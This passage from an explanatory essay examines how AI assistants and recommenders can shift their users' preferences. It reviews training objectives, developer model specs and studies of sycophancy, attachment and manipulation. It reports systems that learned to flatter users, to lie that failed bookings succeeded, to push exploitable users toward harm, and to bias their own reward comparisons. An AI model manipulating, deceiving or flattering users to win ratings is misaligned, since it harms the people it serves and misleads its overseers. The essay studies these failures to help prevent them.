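Chatbots increasingly hold long conversations and remember their users, which gives developers new ways to collect feedback. ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some early versions of Anthropic's Claude asked users to choose between two replies before continuing. If developers trained a model to maximise such ratings over a whole conversation, its objective would be close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not know this to be common practice.

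Memory can make an assistant act on a user's past values even without further training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, models an assistant that represents its user's values as a moving average. At each update, the new estimate is (1 − λ)M + λV, where M is the old estimate, V is the user's current values and λ is the speed of learning. With λ = 0.1, the latest values count for 10 per cent, the previous ones for 9 per cent, and older ones for progressively less, so the assistant serves a blend of the values the user has held over time.

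In this model, the assistant also pulls the user towards its estimate by α(M − V), where α is the strength of its influence. Suppose a user's position has just moved from 0 to 1, while the assistant's estimate is still 0. With λ = 0.1, α = 0.2 and no other influences, the next update raises the estimate to 0.1 and lowers the user's position to 0.8. The two eventually converge at 1/3, so the user loses two thirds of the change. If the assistant instead adopts the user's latest values in full at every update (λ = 1), they converge at about 0.83.

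These strengths are invented, and a real user has friends, books and experiences that influence them in other directions. But the example shows that an assistant can unintentionally hold someone back because its picture of them is out of date. An assistant whose memory updates slowly behaves much like one that optimizes the user's initial reward, and faster updates make it behave more like one that replans for the current self.

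### What developers ask of their models in writing

Developers also train chatbots towards written descriptions of good behaviour, which can favour one self over another more explicitly than ratings do. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one.

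Under this rule, Alice gets her burger. She gave both instructions as a user, so the second replaces the first. This is close to replanning for the current self. OpenAI also shortens very long conversations in ChatGPT by prioritizing the newest and most relevant information, so her first instruction might eventually disappear without her knowing.

A user's earlier selves keep some influence. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants its models to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant. The user's history can also override some of the models' defaults.

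The ranking also lets Alice bind her later self, depending on where she writes her ban on fast food. OpenAI recognises that one person can be both the developer and the user of an application. If Alice built her own diet assistant and put the ban in the developer's instructions, it would outrank anything she later typed as a user. Her earlier wishes would then prevail, as under initial reward, at least until she edited the instructions.

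OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026. The company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, along with smaller edits, but mention no change to the order of instructions.

Search Engine Journal reported that in October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to detect when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support and encourage them to turn to other people. OpenAI is concerned with signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. By its own measurements, which included reviews by clinicians, the change cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. A lonely user might rate the chatbot highly during every conversation and again at the end of the year, so neither real-time nor final reward would train the model to direct that user to other people.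 OpenAI's approach is closer to privileged reward, because it judges responses by a standard of healthy attachment rather than simply by the user's latest wish.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, discusses long-term interests at greater length. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what users are asking for now, the deeper goals behind their requests, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their long-term flourishing.

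These considerations support different objectives. Respect for users' decisions favours the current self. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should try to do it the user's way. Anthropic's hope that people will leave conversations feeling better off resembles final reward, since it concerns how they feel afterwards. Anthropic's advice to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about flattery, manipulation and paternalism adds a standard that may not match the preferences of any of the user's selves.

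Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance is whether the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". This is privileged reward again, with a more thoughtful version of the user as the judge. The test works well for Anthropic's example of someone who wants a piece of code and has no interest in learning to write it. Its result is less clear when the reliance has changed the person. Suppose a student tells Claude in January that she wants to become a good programmer. By June, after months of letting Claude write all her code, she has lost interest in programming and is sincerely happy to depend on it. If she reflects in June, she may endorse that dependence, but it would have dismayed her in January.

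Anthropic partly anticipates this case. It treats reliance differently if a person has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities, which would give the student's wishes in January some authority over her wishes in June. But it also wants Claude to respect her decisions about her own life, and in June she has decided to stop learning. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and asks Claude to balance such considerations, so in a case like hers Claude has to choose between her earlier and later wishes.

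## What do experiments show about shifting preferences and systems that shift them?

The stories of Bob, Alice and the student who lost interest in programming are invented. They assume that people's judgements change, with or without an assistant, and that systems trained on people's ratings learn to change those people. These two claims need separate evidence, because a chatbot might change what its users want even if its training didn't reward this, and a system might learn to change simulated users who are nothing like real ones.

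### How steady are people's judgements?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs, and people could complete up to five sessions within two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

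When shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times, for example, departed from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time. Answers were steadiest when one patient had the advantage on seven of the eight features. Some of these departures must be slips, since they include cases where a person answered the same question differently within one session, which hardly reflects a change in moral outlook.

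Keswani and colleagues therefore also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then measured how much the models from two sessions agreed, beyond chance, on 10,000 random pairs of patients. If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Agreement tended to be lower when more time had passed between the sessions, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). A model fitted to 60 answers is also imprecise, so the models from two sessions would differ somewhat even if the person's views had not changed.

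The 153 people whose answers and fitted models both varied more than the median (the changeable group) were harder to predict than the 147 for whom both varied less (the steady group). A neural network trained on each person's own answers made mistakes about 16 percentage points more often for the changeable group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the difference was about 5 points. This alone doesn't show that anyone's values changed, since a person who answers at random is also hard to predict. Predictions for the changeable group also usually got worse as more questions passed since training. This is stronger evidence of change because constant noise wouldn't cause it, although growing carelessness could.

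Keswani and colleagues looked for patterns in the instability to separate change from noise. The instability wasn't purely random, since it was higher when a person found the two patients nearly equal and when they weighed many features at once. People with steady answers relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. Others kept roughly the same model throughout but applied it inconsistently, which looks like noise around a fixed view. The most changeable group kept altering how much weight they gave each feature.

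Even these patterns have more than one explanation. Someone who considers fewer features in the fourth session may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that preferences can't be separated from mistakes by observing behaviour gives a reason to expect this difficulty.

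The study is also limited because it covers days, not years, and had ordinary people make hypothetical decisions that doctors might make differently. It involved no assistant either, but this makes it useful for studying influence, because it shows that judgements drift when nobody is trying to change them. A study that only compares people's judgements before and after they use a chatbot would count some of that drift as an effect of the chatbot.

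### A month of conversations with a chatbot

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, set topics that weren't personal, or whatever they liked. At the start and end of the trial, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

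| Conversation topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| not personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The group with impersonal topics was the control, and its answers hardly changed, so ordinary drift is an unlikely explanation for the other groups' shift towards AI. The evidence for a shift away from humans is weaker, because only the personal group's decline clearly differed from the control group's.

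However, the groups differed at the start. Almost a third of the personal group would already have chosen an AI, compared with a fifth of the control group, a bigger gap than random assignment would usually produce. The analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who left may have differed from group to group. Shi and colleagues adjust for people's starting preferences, which helps but can't rule out bias from these departures.

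Their laboratory experiments gave a faster result, though it is easy to misread. People recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or a human stranger. They then had a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

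By the study's counts, about 68 per cent of the AI group and 62 per cent of the human group had wanted an AI to begin with. Talking to the AI therefore barely changed its group's overall preference, and most of the gap between the groups comes from people who talked to a human and then wanted a human again. Still, a few minutes with one kind of partner affected which kind people asked for next.

Learning may explain part of this. After people who had wanted a human talked with an AI, their opinion of its emotional support rose to the level that people who wanted an AI had started with. If they had underestimated chatbots, their earlier selves would have little reason to object to the change, much as the film fan wouldn't object to discovering thrillers. Learning doesn't explain the falling interest in human company as easily. People could choose both, so finding a chatbot supportive gave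 them no obvious reason to stop choosing humans, unless they felt that one confidant was enough.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warmer versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and showed interest in the user. In a randomised trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

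In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because the warm versions had lost some of their appeal and the cold ones had gained some. Yet people grew more attached over the same weeks. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the warm versions. At the end, people who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

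Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. A larger share, 45 per cent, came to both like and want it more, as happens at the start of many good friendships. But a month with a warm version did not measurably improve emotional or social health compared with a month with a cold one.

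A reward function learned from people's ratings would show the warm chatbot losing its appeal, while one learned from their wish to continue would show the opposite trend. So even within a single cognitive state, anyone choosing an assistance objective has to decide whether reward means liking or wanting. The timing of the ratings also matters, though less than it did for Bob. The warm versions were still ahead in the twentieth session, so a developer who waited a month would still prefer them, but by a smaller margin.

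Some of the effects seem to require repeated conversations. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and its warmth made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship a month later. Kirk and colleagues caution that people were randomly assigned to the version they talked to, but not to one study or the other. If the finding holds, the one-off experiments that dominate this field can miss changes that build up slowly, and also detect changes that soon fade.

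There is some evidence against the more alarming claims about people's attachment to chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot with people who played word games, and followed up four weeks after the study ended. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 14 chatbot users had gone back to the chatbot and 6 were still using it, while 40 players had gone back to the games and 26 were still playing. This is one of the few studies to check what happened after the conversations stopped, but it was small and measured habits, so people who stopped using the chatbot may still have changed what they want from their friends.

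### What flattery does to a user's judgement

In research on chatbots, sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts warrant. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested its effects over three weeks with 1,364 American adults. Some had twelve conversations with a chatbot that either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a control group had none. The topics included questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

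People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to their chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and persisted. The weekly question was about the particular chatbot each person was using, so people in the sycophantic group may simply have found their chatbot more agreeable, without any change in what they wanted.

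Another result comes closer to a change of standards. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, although they reported spending about as much time with other people. One explanation is that similar evenings with friends now seemed less satisfying. In the DR-MDP, that would be a new Rθ applied to similar steps. But the evenings may have been worse, and the results fit either explanation. The difference is also small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned this measure as exploratory. They found no significant effect on how well people felt understood by others or on their intellectual humility.

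In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a style therefore means relying on the preferences they have just after a conversation they enjoyed.

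A single conversation can also change how someone judges their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with a less agreeable one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two experiments in which 1,605 people read replies to imaginary conflicts found larger effects. These effects did not depend on whether people believed the reply came from an AI or from another person.

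In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Anyone collecting ratings at that point would be asking people whose views had just shifted, as with influenced Bob. People may also enjoy agreement, and might have rated the replies highly even if their views hadn't changed.

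The chatbot in the live experiment was about as agreeable as commercial ones. Cheng and colleagues found that eleven widely used models endorsed users' actions, on average, 49 per cent more often than people did. However, the experiments measured opinions straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether people who felt blameless at that point later apologised.

### Do trained systems learn to change people?

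These studies all measured how a chatbot affected people, but none trained a system on people's reactions to see whether it would learn to shift their preferences. Research that does train systems this way has mostly used simulated users, because the experiment would be hard to justify on real people.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes could change. The users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to see. Users with particular tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to keep engaged. One recommender maximised engagement at the next step only, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement.

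The paper scores the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. Random recommendations stand in for having no recommender, so the last set of scores is close to a comparison with inaction.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
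|---|---|---|---|
| looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| plans for the long term, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term planner scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped create, and worst when judged by users' initial and undisturbed preferences. It had moved most users toward a narrow set of tastes that made them easy to engage. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, but less. The version with a penalty was also rewarded for satisfying the initial and undisturbed preferences, and it gave up some engagement to do so.

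The experiment by Carroll and colleagues shows that ordinary training can find a strategy that changes users, even when no one asks for one. It can't show how often this happens on real platforms, because Carroll and colleagues wrote the rules by which the simulated users changed and chose a setting in which a planner would gain from changing them. Unlike much of the later work, this experiment is about users' preferences themselves.

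In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a chatbot, the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Although its makers had already trained it for safety, it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In therapy conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also agreed with extreme political opinions and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

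The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to subtler attempts to talk users out of the trip.

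Most of this manipulates users' ratings without changing what they want. The therapy and political conversations last for a single reply, and the user's wishes are fixed before it. In the booking task, the user comes to believe something false. Only one setting has the structure of Bob's case. A user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asks for advice. If the user goes ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks and push such users towards the act. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which should reward influence more, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two.

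The 2 per cent result may also apply to one person over time, though nobody has tested this. Somebody might be easy to exploit on two evenings out of a hundred, when they are lonely or have been drinking. A model that can detect this from the conversation could behave differently on those evenings, and an average over all hundred would hardly show it.

A newer result, easily confused with these, comes from *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), which shows how a model can bias the comparisons that developers use to train it. The researchers prepared a language model so that, for certain prompts, it gave either a good answer that mentioned the word "AI" or a worse answer that didn't. Another model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and favoured the good ones. Because the comparisons recorded only which answer won, the reward model learned to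 reward the word as well as the quality. Further training raised the share of answers containing the word from 19 per cent to 100 per cent.

Nobody's preferences changed. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word in 79 per cent of cases. Human judges showed the same pattern when they compared the prepared model's answers. Hahm and colleagues got similar effects with brand names and political propaganda by sampling several answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest.

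This is a failure to learn a fixed target, like the frozen reward model in the Atari game. It would happen even if people never changed, and better data could in principle correct it. A model that ended up praising one brand might later persuade its users to prefer that brand, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers also deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, so the experiment does not show how often such links arise on their own.

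### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, produced results resembling those in the simulations. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, on 24 and 25 April, and found that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday, 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

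The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and user ratings also played a part in the decision to release the model. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. The company called this an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

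Before the release, OpenAI had also let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was that OpenAI had treated the users' approval, though sincere, as evidence that the model was good for them.

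OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help against flattery that people soon tire of, as they tired of the warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It helps less when the assistant changes the person who will later report being satisfied, as Alice's assistant did.

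The episode confirms that ratings from real users can contribute to a more sycophantic product. It doesn't show that the model learned to change anyone's preferences, since people can give flattery a thumbs-up without their preferences changing. Neither statement covers whether the people who used the model that weekend wanted anything different afterwards.

### What nobody has measured

No study described here measures a lasting change in preferences caused by a deployed assistant. The trial by Shi and colleagues comes closest, because it used ChatGPT and found a shift after a month. But it relied on what people said they would choose, and the researchers asked them on the last day, right after four weeks of daily conversations. Shi and colleagues leave open whether people then turned to friends less often. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise don't know whether the effects they found would grow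 or level off over months or years of use.

A better study would give an assistant to some people and not to others, follow up with both groups long after the conversations ended, and record what people actually did. Companies that run chatbots could do part of this with their own data, but they would still need a comparison group that didn't use the product.

No experiment here combines the two lines of research by training a chatbot on real users' ratings over long conversations and then checking whether it shifts their preferences more than an untrained version would. The simulations suggest that it might, given a good enough training method, and the trials suggest that people's preferences can be shifted. It is unknown whether the training would find the ways of shifting preferences that work on real people.

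Even a well-documented change in preferences wouldn't establish normative ambiguity, which requires a person's earlier and later selves to each have a view about how the person should be helped during the other's time. Someone who now prefers to confide in a chatbot may be glad of the change, and their earlier self might not have minded. To learn whether people hold such views, researchers would have to ask them on the first day how they would want to be helped if their preferences changed, and on the last day how they would have wanted to be helped at the start. The trials described here report only how people felt about the present and what they expected to choose next.

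## Can an assistant be kept from influencing what a person wants?

Developers who can't decide which version of Bob should judge a system might try to avoid the question by building one that never changes him. This would rule out cases where a system gains by changing the person who judges it. It wouldn't settle every case, because Nadia's wishes about her lease and Alice's about fast food can change without the assistant's influence.

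### Planning only a few steps ahead

Influencing a person often earns a system a bad rating now but better ratings later. A system that optimizes only the next rating has no incentive to accept the bad one. Under real-time reward, a one-step system leaves natural Bob alone, because he rates inaction at +10 and conspiracy theories at −100.

Some researchers have therefore recommended short horizons, while others have found that longer ones can remove certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating several effects of the horizon.

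A system's training horizon limits how it can influence a person. If winning someone over to a cause takes twenty conversations, a system trained on episodes of ten can't carry out the plan during training, so it never learns that the plan works. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and rules none out.

Whether influence is worthwhile also depends on the horizon. The system can convert Bob in a single step, but under real-time reward this is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple model in which a person has two possible reward functions and every action has a deterministic outcome. In some situation the system can reach, one action permanently changes the person's reward function from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the change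 than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

This happens because the system loses points for the change once but gains from it at every later step, so a long enough future outweighs the person's initial objection, however strong. If changing someone loses 1,000 points and then raises each later rating by 0.1, the gains make up for the loss after 10,000 steps. A chatbot that gives someone ten replies a day would reach that point in less than three years.

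The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Williams and colleagues couldn't train their chatbot stably over even ten steps. This difficulty offers some protection for now, but it will weaken as training methods improve.

### When short planning does the harm

A system that optimizes only one step ahead can still harm users, because it can't take later effects into account. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait immediately raises a user's engagement but leaves them disillusioned with the feed.

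Suppose a user who trusts her news feed opens nine articles a day if it shows clickbait and six if it shows ordinary news. After a day of clickbait she no longer trusts the feed, and the next day she opens only one article if it shows clickbait and two if it shows ordinary news. A day of ordinary news restores her trust.

A one-step system shows clickbait whenever she trusts the feed and ordinary news whenever she doesn't. She opens nine articles one day and two the next, or 55 over ten days. She would open 60 if the system showed ordinary news every day, and a system that looks two days ahead and replans daily will do that. But a system that plans for exactly ten days will show clickbait on the last day, for a total of 63, because her disappointment comes after the plan ends.

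YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a horizon long enough to make clickbait unrewarding may also let a system learn slower strategies, such as making the feed addictive.

All these effects can appear in a single case. In one of their worked examples, the system commits at the start either to doing nothing or to influencing the person. Doing nothing earns 1 per step, so its total over a horizon of H steps is H. Influence takes two steps to change the person, who rates each of them at −10. The changed person then rates the following steps at 9, 8, 7 and so on, one point lower each time. For horizons of two or more, the total for influence is

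−20 + 9 + 8 + 7 + … = −½H² + 11.5H − 41.

| Horizon | Total for inaction | Total for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 25 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a planning horizon of one step, the system can't change the person. With two to five steps it can, but it scores worse if it does. Influencing the person is the best choice for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and beyond that it becomes a bad choice again because the person's enthusiasm fades. A developer who noticed the problem at ten steps could fix it by changing the horizon to five steps or to sixteen. The result for long horizons doesn't contradict the theorem, because the changed person's ratings keep falling, which makes the long-run average worse than under inaction.

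Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps. They consider the case contrived, and real cases are probably more regular.

Planning only a short way ahead also makes an assistant less useful. In the dinner example, an assistant that plans a single evening ahead never orders groceries. Short planning doesn't help someone whose preferences have already changed, either. Influenced Bob rates conspiracy theories at +100, so a one-step system keeps showing them to him.

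### Why a one-step system may not be short-sighted

Carroll and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted. A program that makes no plans can come to act as if it does when developers repeatedly retrain it on a long-term measure of success.

Suppose a video site shows Bob whatever has the highest predicted score, where the score is the sum of his ratings today and on the next two days. The first predictions come from data collected while the site chose at random each day between showing him conspiracy theories and showing him nothing. Developers then run a system that uses these predictions but still occasionally tries the lower-scoring option, and they fit new predictions to its logs. The predictions below ignore the small effect of those trials on later days.

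| Bob today | Shown today | Prediction from the random period | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural | nothing | −57.5 | 30 |
| natural | conspiracy theories | −122.5 | 100 |
| influenced | nothing | −167.5 | −80 |
| influenced | conspiracy theories | 77.5 | 300 |

The first system leaves natural Bob alone and shows conspiracy theories to influenced Bob. Previously, if natural Bob saw a conspiracy theory and became influenced, the site might well have shown him nothing the next day, which influenced Bob hates. Now it shows him the conspiracy theories he wants on both of the following days, so the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. The retrained system therefore shows natural Bob a conspiracy theory, which turns him into influenced Bob.

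Each time developers retrain the program, they measure the long-term results of its current policy and switch to whichever actions did best. In reinforcement learning, this is called policy improvement. Repeating these steps is a standard way to find a good long-term policy, and here the developers carry them out themselves.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that long-term results can also affect training when the score covers only one step. They study programs that can improve their predictions about people either by understanding people better or by making people easier to predict. An incentive to change people is "hidden" if the program learns to behave as though the incentive weren't there.

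In one of their tests, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero. In any single round, its best guess is zero for both. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error in that round, but makes the other number perfectly predictable in the next. With ordinary training, the program learned to guess zero.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. A program that had recently made the odd guess had an easier task, so it scored well and was more likely to be copied. In some cases the programs strongly favoured the odd guess, although nobody had changed the error they were supposed to minimise. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and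 further.

A company could produce a similar effect by testing two versions of a feed for a month and keeping the one with the more engaged users. This favours whichever version has made its users easier to engage, even if both versions optimise only for the next interaction.

Krueger and colleagues tried to keep programs from influencing their users by rotating the programs between separate copies of the environment. If one program made its users more predictable, another program would benefit. This worked in simple tests but not in a news recommender.

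### Judging by the person who would have been

Another approach lets the system plan as far ahead as it likes but doesn't allow the people it has changed to judge it. Carroll and colleagues call this natural shifts reward. Each step is scored by the preferences the person would have had by then if the assistant had done nothing:

U(ξ) = Σₜ Σθ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The inner sum covers every cognitive state the person might have been in, weighting each by how likely it would have been if the assistant had done nothing. If someone had a 50 per cent chance of losing interest in chess by December without the assistant, then the state in which they still love chess and the state in which they have lost interest get equal weight in December, whatever the assistant has done.

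Under this rule, the assistant leaves natural Bob alone, because he would have stayed as he was if it had done nothing. Unlike initial reward, the rule also accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. Nadia's later self judges the later years of her lease, so the assistant chooses the village house, which scores 11 against 7.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the best plan under the rule is to show him one last conspiracy theory and then stop, because he would be his natural self from the second step if the system did nothing. But if the system makes a new plan at every step, it keeps putting off the stop, as it did with Derek under final reward.

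Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop a related method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it deliberately, and they suggest people's political beliefs as an example. Their agent evaluates each action as though the delicate part will develop as it would have after some default action, so in its own calculations it gains nothing by interfering with that part.

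In one illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and collects the 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it doesn't try to preserve or restore their position.

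That seems right for an assistant too. If a friend persuades Bob to take up gardening, the assistant should help him garden. But the result depends on the default. One simple default is that the person's current preferences will never change, which makes the method a version of replanning for the current self, with the same weaknesses.

An assistant can still influence what a person wants even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. Had the assistant done nothing, Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet, so an assistant that optimizes natural shifts reward still pushes him into a life he hates. This objective also fails in the clickbait example. Without clickbait, the user would have gone on trusting her feed, so the system scores every day by what a trusting user would open. Ten days of clickbait score 90, and ten days of ordinary news score 60. The real user opens nine articles on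 the first day, stops trusting the feed, and opens one on each of the other days, for a total of 18.

Farquhar and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a simulated recommender, where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which makes them like it more. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

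They conclude that such methods are safe only in what they call stable settings, where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives rough handling. People's political views may be stable in this sense, since most people cope with influences from many directions. But if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them, an agent will radicalise them even without an incentive to do so.

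### Forbidding influence altogether

A stricter rule prohibits these side effects as well. Carroll and colleagues propose maximising real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been:

maximise E[Σₜ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction).

For some tasks this works very well. The ten lunches don't affect how hungry the person will be on later days, so the assistant can order exactly what the person will want each day. It can also choose Nadia's house, because neither lease changes how her preferences develop.

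However, inaction is the only policy that satisfies the constraint in Bob's, Derek's, Diana's and Charlie's cases. Most people will accept that for Bob, but for Tom, who has severe depression, inaction means he never receives the treatment he would be glad of.

The constraint is even stricter if we take the definition of a cognitive state literally. The definition includes a person's beliefs, so an assistant violates the constraint by answering a question, since the answer changes what the person believes. Even an assistant that only does the laundry could violate it, because its user might spend the free evenings painting and come to love it.

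A designer could relax the constraint by allowing small departures from the natural course, or by counting only changes in certain preferences. Both are sensible, but someone then has to decide how much change is acceptable and which preferences matter. Farquhar and colleagues similarly say that choosing what to treat as delicate in their own method is a complicated ethical decision.

### Learning goals that the agent can't steer

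Developers could also try to protect the process by which an assistant learns its goals. Such a process takes everything the agent has done and observed, and assigns a probability to each possible reward function. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties it might have:

- It is **unriggable** if the agent's choice of policy can't change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by the agent's chance of ending up with each.
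- It is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter.

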